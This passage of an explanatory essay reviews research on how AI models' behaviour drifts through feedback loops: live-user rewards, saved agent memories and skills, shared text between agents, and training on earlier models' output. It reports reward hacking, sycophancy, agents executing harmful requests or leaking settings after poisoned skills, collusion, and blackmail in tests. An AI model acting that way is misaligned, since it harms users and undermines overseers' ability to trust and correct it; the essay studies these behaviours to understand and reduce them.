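Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from collecting the data to calculating the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. This is true by definition, but it doesn't cover reward hacking, which happens where the reward differs from what users want.

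The argument is most convincing when users can judge the result themselves. Programmers find out fairly quickly whether code runs. Engagement fell when Meta released version 12, although the reward model had predicted a clear improvement. Even the GPT-4o case offers some support, since users needed only a weekend to identify the flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed.

In each of these cases, though, the company had to look at something other than the reward to find the problem, and then intervene. Cursor discovered the unnecessary questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, Meta relied on its A/B test, and OpenAI responded to complaints after a release that users in its own trial had liked. Such independent checks become more important if companies automate more of the loop. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes updating models from their experience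 with users without human annotation or simulated tasks, which would leave fewer independent measurements to compare with the reward.

Users can't object to problems they haven't noticed. In the simulated booking task, a customer would give a good rating straight away and discover the lie only later. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the feedback can reflect code that crashes but not a security flaw found months later. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished piece of work. This should help with visible mistakes, but a finished program can still contain hidden ones.

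Problems that affect few people are also easy to miss in an average. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a share that Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at about 560,000 people. A trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. If the new version responded badly to all 70, the average rating would barely change. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms, but it does show that a group too small to noticeably change a test's average can include hundreds of thousands of people.

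The argument fails most clearly when people like what harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's assistant, and flagged those with the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This finding supports part of what the simulations had to assume, that real users reward conversations that may be bad for them. It doesn't prove that harm followed, and the study notes that some people may want to defer to an AI.

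Experiments give more direct evidence of harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or broke the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. In an earlier version of the study, with 1,604 participants, people nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that trained on those ratings would make the problem worse while its users' reactions suggested that the model was improving.

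Warning users about flattery may not be enough to change their reactions. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support. Several participants described their chatbot as a "yes-man", and those who recognised the flattery still felt drawn to it. One wished that the chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more".

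## How can behaviour change after release when the weights do not?

A company that trains on users' reactions changes its model's weights. A model with fixed weights can also start to behave differently, because its output depends on the text it reads. This text, called the context, includes the conversation so far and anything the surrounding software adds, such as saved notes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the output for a task x as

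y = π([x; M(x)])

Here π is the fixed model, M is a store of past experience, and M(x) is the part of the store that the software retrieves for this task. If M grows after every task, the same model can respond differently to the same request. This matters most for agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, for example by browsing the web or running programs.

| Where the change sits | What varies | What stays | How it returns to the model | What clears it |
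|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Drafts, answers and feedback | Whatever still fits in the context | The software resends it with each new message | A new conversation |
| Saved memory | Notes about users and past tasks | Notes that the agent or its software keeps | The software retrieves notes that resemble the new task | Deleting the notes |
| Tools, skills and workflows | Programs and written procedures | Those that seemed to work | The agent loads them for similar tasks | Deleting or repairing them |
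| Text outside the system | Posts, prompts and other agents' messages | Whatever people or agents repost | Search, a shared history or a user who pastes it in | Often nothing that one user or company controls |

### Feedback within one conversation

Reward hacking usually develops while training changes a model's weights, but it can also develop within a single conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had models edit 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities scored every draft by the same written criteria. No one scored more than one draft from the same series.

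When GPT-3.5 was both the writer and the judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both. Another copy of the judge, which saw one draft at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap came from the conversation and not just from using a model as a judge. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different amounts of the history. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are now old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current systems.

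A loop like this can also have side effects. Pan and colleagues describe another 2024 study in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging. In tests with simulated people, the tweets also became more toxic.

Both of these loops refine an output, because each round edits the same text. A loop can also refine a policy, which is how a system chooses what to do. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested this with maths problems that a model could solve by running code or by reasoning unaided. The scoring deducted 0.7 points for using code and 0.2 for reasoning unaided. A right answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Because the deduction for code is 0.5 points larger, code is worth using only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem (0.5 ÷ 5), or more than about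 42 on an easy one (0.5 ÷ 1.2).

The models worked through up to five easy problems, with their choices and rewards added to the context, and then tried hard ones. Two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B had extra training to encourage them to use code. One was trained on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the other by reinforcement learning with a bonus for using code (GRPO).

| Model | Code use with no easy problems | Code use after five | Accuracy with no easy problems | Accuracy after five |
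|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 47% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57% | 17% | 59% | 45% |

The last row fits the strongest sense of "matters more". Reinforcement learning had made the model use code more often, but five easy problems reduced its use of code to well below the original level and worsened its answers to hard problems. However, the researchers designed the easy problems to make code look wasteful, and accuracy didn't fall steadily as more were added.

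A change of this kind exists only within the conversation, so starting a new one undoes it. But it can happen again if the conditions stay the same. In the essay experiment, every series of drafts began with an empty conversation, and the judge's scores still moved away from the human scores.

### Notes that survive a new conversation

A change in an agent's behaviour can persist after the conversation is cleared if the agent has already recorded it in its notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,600 tasks, using two agent frameworks (software that gives a model memory and tools). In each task, a user makes a claim during a five-message chat. The software then wipes the conversation and asks three neutral questions in a new one, so only the agent's notes can carry the claim across.

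In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent recorded this preference. In a new conversation, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent told the client to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so some of this difference may come from the claims themselves. A test on one model, MiniMax-M3, gives better evidence that the notes cause the problem. When Mao and colleagues firmly instructed the model not to save claims, its failure rate returned to the level of runs with no saved note.

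Saving a claim can also distort it. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well* that memory systems raised sycophancy by up to 40% compared with letting the model read the conversation itself. They mainly blame the software that extracts short snippets from users' messages, because it can keep a misconception and lose the correction. Repeated summarising can cause similar errors, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how it can change the strength of a stored preference. Such errors are drift if they are random, but a summariser that regularly loses corrections pushes the agent in one direction.

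Stored preferences can also affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about traits such as impatience or concern with cost. In situations where those traits were irrelevant, the models chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral notes. The researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios as a stress test, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

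Newer models are less easily swayed. GPT-6-Sol relied on users' claims in 15% of runs with one framework and 13% with the other, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more sycophancy in some models but found no increase in GPT 5.1 from users' earlier conversations. However, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate of the later models that Mao and colleagues tested. The framework can matter as much as the model, since GLM-5.1 failed in 70% of runs with one framework and 21% with the other.

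### Agents that learn from their own work

Many agents record their experience to improve. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied four ways in which an agent can change itself: training its own model, saving memories, making or adopting tools, and revising its workflow (the order of steps it follows). They found safety problems with all four, although only self-training changes the weights.

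In a study of memory, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. It produced the harmful code in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

Experience from harmless tasks can have this effect because it consists of ways to get things done. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on web and household tasks, and all of them carried out more harmful requests after saving experience from harmless ones. GPT-4o's rate on harmful web requests rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories mattered, not just the length of the prompt.

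Some of the increase occurred because the agents became more competent. In 18–39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the memories mainly helped the agent format its output correctly and so complete a task it would otherwise have failed. On the web tasks, the share was 0–17%. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse some harmless requests.

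Workflows can change in a similar way. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, then chose the version that performed best on programming problems. This version generated three solutions and combined or selected from them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step could favour a more detailed solution. In one example, it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over a simulation that only printed text. The search scored only coding ability, so losing refusals did not lower a workflow's score.

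An agent that writes its own tools can reuse one where it is no longer safe. For example, it might write a tool that unpacks archives, then use it on a malicious archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, this sort of unsafe reuse occurred in the second task 65.5% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether writing a new tool each time would be safer.

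*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) tested whether harmful procedures survive a nearly complete reset. Each task began with a new conversation and a clean computer environment, and the agent kept only its library of skills (saved procedures). For example, a user might ask for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and tell the agent to save it as the team's standard. When someone setting up the project later asked for the standard scripts, the agent would install one that leaks the settings.

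The researchers tested 21 combinations of four agents and several skill-learning methods, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the final session, and 15 caused harm there. The numbers fall because harm requires the agent to write an unsafe skill, retrieve it and then follow it. With two of the learning methods, the agent OpenClaw retrieved unsafe skills in 35.3% of the final tasks and caused harm in 21.3%. If all the harm came from those skills, about three in five tasks with a retrieval ended in harm. With another method, OpenClaw wrote unsafe skills but never retrieved them, and it caused no harm.

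Half of the tasks before the final session were deliberately malicious. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results because their tests used requests that an agent should refuse, whereas the final tasks here were harmless. A few malicious tasks were enough to cause most of the increase in harm. In two of the combinations, three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

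### Why some memories spread

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a common design in which an agent saves interactions that received good feedback and later retrieves those most similar to a new task. Some saved interactions therefore influence the agent more than others, and one that it uses often can lead it to save more interactions with the same lesson.

Suppose the agent retrieves each copy of a note in a fraction q of sessions. After a fraction s of those retrievals, it saves another copy of the lesson, and it deletes each copy with probability d per session. The expected number of copies then changes each session by a factor of

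1 + qs − d

If q is 0.4, s is 0.5 and d is 0.05, the factor is 1.15, and the number of copies doubles in about five sessions. If the agent retrieves an equally accurate note in only 5% of sessions, the factor is 0.975 and the note gradually disappears.

A single entry can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which led it to associate refunds with high ratings. The test was too small to show how often such a collapse happens.

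A broader test used 40 invented histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 chose an action that had earned good feedback before but was now against the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories, none of the models did so.

When several agents share a history, one agent's success can influence the rest. In another experiment by Han, Xiong and colleagues, eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly decided whether to collude, and each could see all the past choices and rewards. In one version of the game, colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if enough agents joined in and by 0.8 if too few did, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. Colluding therefore increases an agent's capital on average if it succeeds more than half the time. The table shows how often each of the other seven agents must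 collude to reach that success rate, if they decide independently.

| Colluders needed for success | Rate above which colluding pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

These thresholds help explain the results. Over three rounds, collusion spread when success required two or four colluders, but declined, often to almost nothing, when success required six or eight. With four required, reinforcement learning against collusion had cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, very close to the tipping point. In one run with this version of the model, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

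In that run, colluding meant sharing information, so the result is better evidence of how conventions spread than of wrongdoing. The effects of training also persisted better in a different game, where agents had to argue for either a higher or a lower number. Agents trained to stick to their side kept doing so for six rounds, while the untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly broke from their roles.

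### Text that people and agents copy

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides some evidence of how agents respond to one another's text. *MoltNet* (2026) tracked 148,000 agents for a month. They posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then moved away from the personas they had declared. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a lot of duplicated and formulaic text. However, people can tell their agents what to post, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) points out that public records can't distinguish those posts from ones the agents produced on their own, even for viral themes such as the religion-like "Crustafarianism".

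The evidence that chatbot personas spread through people is mostly anecdotal. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts and described users, mainly of GPT-4o, who believed they had awakened a conscious persona. These personas often wrote about spirals and self-awareness. Some users shared "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also made "spores", text that can recreate a particular persona in a new conversation or on another company's model. Clearing the chat therefore has little lasting effect if the user pastes the text back in.

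Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the right sort. This informal test suggests that text can carry a persona between conversations, but it doesn't show how many people encountered the seeds or how many seeds failed to spread. The personas could also have resembled each other without copying, because many users were talking to the same model. The surge began in early April 2025, after GPT-4o's update of 27 March but before 10 April, when ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats. This timing makes the update a more likely trigger than memory, though copying may have helped the personas spread later.

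*Persona Parasitology* proposes that selection acts on the text that gets copied, so a persona can seem kind even if the text behind it spreads at users' expense. Text that depends on a long relationship with a user should tend to do less harm than text that spreads through public posts, because a badly harmed user may stop taking part. The essay also predicted that distinct variants would appear, and said that personas still looking much the same in late 2026 would count against strong selection.

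Public posts may also have influenced Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. It said old code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X.

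A change to the system prompt may not fully explain Grok's behaviour. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an update the previous weekend had added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on the day of the incident. In a post a few days later, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, Musk also blamed the model itself and complained that changing the system prompt had not solved the problem.

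Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats the incident as an example of a trait spreading through shared text, and speculates that more dangerous goals could spread between copies of a model in the same way. Grok's replies were public, so later replies could have picked up the persona from earlier ones. But xAI's statement mentions only users' posts, not Grok's own replies. If xAI's account is right, starting a new conversation would not have fixed the problem, because the faulty code could have brought extremist posts into that one too.

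## What happens when a model's output is used to train later models?

Companies fine-tune new models partly on answers from earlier ones, and the web text they collect for pretraining includes more and more machine-written text. A later model can therefore learn an earlier model's habit by imitation, even if nothing in its own training rewards it. Once a habit is in the training data, deleting a conversation or an agent's notes does not remove it.

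### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

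The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI also compared answers to the same task generated during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

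That reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the words also became more common in answers without it, by nearly the same relative amount. Suppose mentions of goblins rise from 1% to 2% of answers with the prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.02% of answers without it. Both rates double, although almost all the mentions are still in answers with the prompt. A nearly equal relative increase corresponds to a transfer close to 1 in the earlier equation for spillover between tasks, provided nothing else favoured the words in answers without the prompt.

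OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

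OpenAI measured the word counts, the reward's preference for creature words and the parallel rise in their use without the Nerdy prompt. It inferred the rest of the loop, in which rewarded answers become fine-tuning examples and make the next model more likely to use the words. It did not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples. GPT-5.5 may also have learned the words from the faulty reward, since its training began before anyone had identified the problem. The evidence that the reward encouraged the habit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that reused answers passed it on to the next model.

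A harmless habit like mentioning goblins is useful for tracing how a trait passes to later models, because a program can count the mentions in millions of answers and few users ask for them. A rise in flattery is harder to trace, because users, graders and developers all influence it and people disagree about what counts as flattery. But the spread of goblins doesn't show how far a harmful trait would spread, because safety training discourages many harmful traits, while nothing discouraged the goblins for months.

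### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out creature words is possible because they are visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can also pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard procedure:

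1. Tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune another copy, the student, on the remaining answers without mentioning owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the model's activations, the values passed between its layers, in one direction. This shift makes the model more likely to choose owls and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar shift, and with it the preference for owls. When Blank and colleagues reversed the student's change along that direction,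 more than half of the trait disappeared.

Their explanation also predicts which traits will pass to a student. For 4 of the 16 animals they tested in the model Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the teacher's shift directly to the original model did not make it favour the animal, and none of those four preferences passed.

Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect requires a teacher and student with the same base model. This fits the explanation, because the shift that represents owls in one model has different side effects on numbers in another. Feng and colleagues have since found weak transfer between different base models. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing number sequences, and its preference can pass to a different model. Those answers contain subtle traces of the preference that people and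 AI judges can often identify.

The training method strongly affects how well a teacher model's preference transfers to a student. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But they had used the same learning rate for add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues chose a suitable rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced a strong preference.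 Repeating a small dataset many times worked much less well than adding new examples.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. In one test, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals with that prompt, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

A developer who trains each new version from the same base model on the previous version's answers creates the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest. The new version might then pick up some of an unwanted trait even if the developer deletes every answer that visibly shows it. It is still unclear how much this matters for commercial models. Most experiments have tested simple preferences, and the student models trained only on the teacher's data, whereas companies mix data from many sources.

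### When rare content disappears

Besides preserving things that the developer tried to remove, as in subliminal learning, training on a model's output can lose things that the developer wants to keep. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write a replacement for the whole dataset. They fine-tuned the next model on the replacement and repeated the process for several generations. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the model in generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

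Shumailov and colleagues use the term model collapse for the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

Rare content goes first because of sampling. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance that a word with frequency p is missing from a new batch of M words as

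(1 − p)^M

A word that occurs on average once per million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of a million words, and a 0.7% chance with five million. If a batch that lacks the word replaces all earlier text, and the next model gives unseen words no probability, the word never returns. This loss is drift, because the word's expected frequency stays the same from one round to the next.

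Developers rarely throw away all their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models on simple children's stories, then on stories the models had written. When each new set replaced the last, the loss of a small GPT-2 model rose from 1.82 in the first round to 2.39 in the fourth. When the researchers added the new stories to the existing ones instead, the loss fell to 1.74. The extra data can't explain the whole difference, because the loss still rose to 2.18 when they replaced the old stories with a purely synthetic set as large as the combined one.

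They also worked out the error in a much simpler case, where each model fits a linear relationship to data from the one before. Suppose the noise in a single round adds 1 to the squared error. If new data replace the old, the error after n rounds is n. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the pool, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

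which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the developer replaces the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each time, round i adds 1/i, and the total grows slowly without limit.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Researchers still disagree about whether accumulating data prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment on pictures of faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

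Some of the more alarming results are compatible with the reassuring ones for the same reason. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, but a model can stop improving as its dataset grows even if its error stays bounded. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and suggests that models may need fresh real data in every round to stay reliable in the long term.

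Fresh human data can also undo an unwanted habit, because it pulls the model back towards human text. Hardt, who treats human text as a stable signal, calculates how quickly this happens. If each training set contains 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model and human writing halves in about seven rounds, the same rate as in the earlier example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking. Now suppose the developer keeps all earlier data, and 10% of each addition is fresh human text. After many rounds, the gap is roughly proportional to

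1 ÷ t^0.1

where t is the number of rounds. It then halves only when the number of rounds grows about a thousandfold, since 2^10 is 1,024. Keeping old data therefore helps to preserve rare content, but it also preserves old habits. The calculation assumes unlimited data in every round, so it leaves out drift.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider total collapse unlikely, since companies add to their data instead of replacing it. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare content more seriously. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, image models that trained on accumulated data still produced a range of faces but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

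### Publication selects as well as copies

Drift has less effect as the amount of text grows, but selection does not. Suppose a word occurs once per million words, and each round replaces a billion words of text. The word appears about 1,000 times per round, so drift would typically change its frequency by about a fifth over 50 rounds. If editors and ranking systems remove an extra 10% of its uses in every round, its frequency falls to about 0.5% of the original level after 50 rounds.

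People publish the model-written drafts they like, search engines rank the results, and automated tests reject code that fails. Riis adds filters of this kind to a mathematical model in which simple generators predict each word from the few words before it. Some of the generators also look ahead, choosing words that lead to acceptable continuations.

The long-run result depends on what the filter rewards. If it rewards only what is already typical, the text converges to a state that a generator with a short memory could reproduce, and looking ahead no longer helps. If it rewards correctness, quality or novelty, and meeting that standard takes structure that a short memory can't produce, some of that structure survives. Riis proves this second result for filters that favour better text gradually, but not for every filter with a sharp cutoff.

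Even a useful filter can remove valuable material. A published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts, and a software patch leaves out most of the debugging. Models trained on the published versions get good examples of finished work but fewer examples of how to search for a solution. In an illustration using Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, training on unfiltered generated text made the output more generic. A filter that kept only continuations the generator could sustain preserved more of the original three-word patterns but made the text more repetitive.

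Riis does not claim that modern language models behave exactly like these generators, and the theory does not measure how strongly real websites select text. But the goblins fit selection better than drift, because OpenAI found that its reward favoured creature words in most of the datasets it checked.

### Stories about AI in the training data

Pretraining data also contain text about AI itself, from science fiction to research on how models deceive people. A model might learn from this text how an AI assistant is supposed to behave, so warnings about dangerous AI could help produce the behaviour they describe. This would become a feedback loop if people wrote about one model's behaviour and a later model learned from what they wrote. Experiments have tested the second step by changing the training text and measuring the effect on the model.

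In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, which differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the last two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The models then answered questions that offered a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

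| Pretraining data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the better test because the researchers had written no documents to match them, but had written thousands to match each question based on an article. Stories of well-behaved AI still had a large effect on answers to the textbook questions, while stories of misaligned AI had no effect.

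Much of the benefit survived later training. After identical fine-tuning on example conversations and preferences, and with a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout, with misalignment rates after fine-tuning of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively.

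But after fine-tuning, the model that had read extra stories about misaligned AI also chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. This is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI systems they read about. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the hypothesis in the company's own training. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI helped as much as documents about aligned AI, which suggests that both kinds mainly make the relevant ideas more familiar to the model. Later training can then use those ideas to encourage good behaviour. The benefits were clear in chat, especially early in reinforcement learning, but did not extend to most tests of scheming by agents.

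Other experiments support the idea that early training data affects how a model responds to later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduced material about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of its values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after further training designed to bring out the persona. Testing only the base model could therefore miss an effect of its training data.

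Anthropic has trained Claude on similar material and found that documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems improved its behaviour in tests very unlike the training text. A summary of this work, *Original: Teaching Claude Why*, reports that such material cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, and that models that were better aligned before reinforcement learning remained so throughout it.

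According to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, Anthropic thinks the original misbehaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The success of the new stories doesn't establish this, because good examples can correct a problem that had another cause. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is more direct evidence, since removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But they tested a small model, trained once and without reinforcement learning, on multiple-choice questions, so their experiment can't show how much of a commercial agent's behaviour comes from what people have written about AI.

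## How does choosing among models shape what they do?

Data and rewards shape each version of a model, but developers usually make several versions and keep only some of them. Choosing which to keep is also a form of optimisation. It is slower than training and uses far less information, but it can favour behaviour that training discourages.

### When copying the winners changes the behaviour

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by getting better at predicting or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

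An incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough training and a large enough model. Otherwise it is hidden. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the example, the incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are more predictable than others. It stays hidden from an algorithm that scores each prediction separately and has no data on who comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

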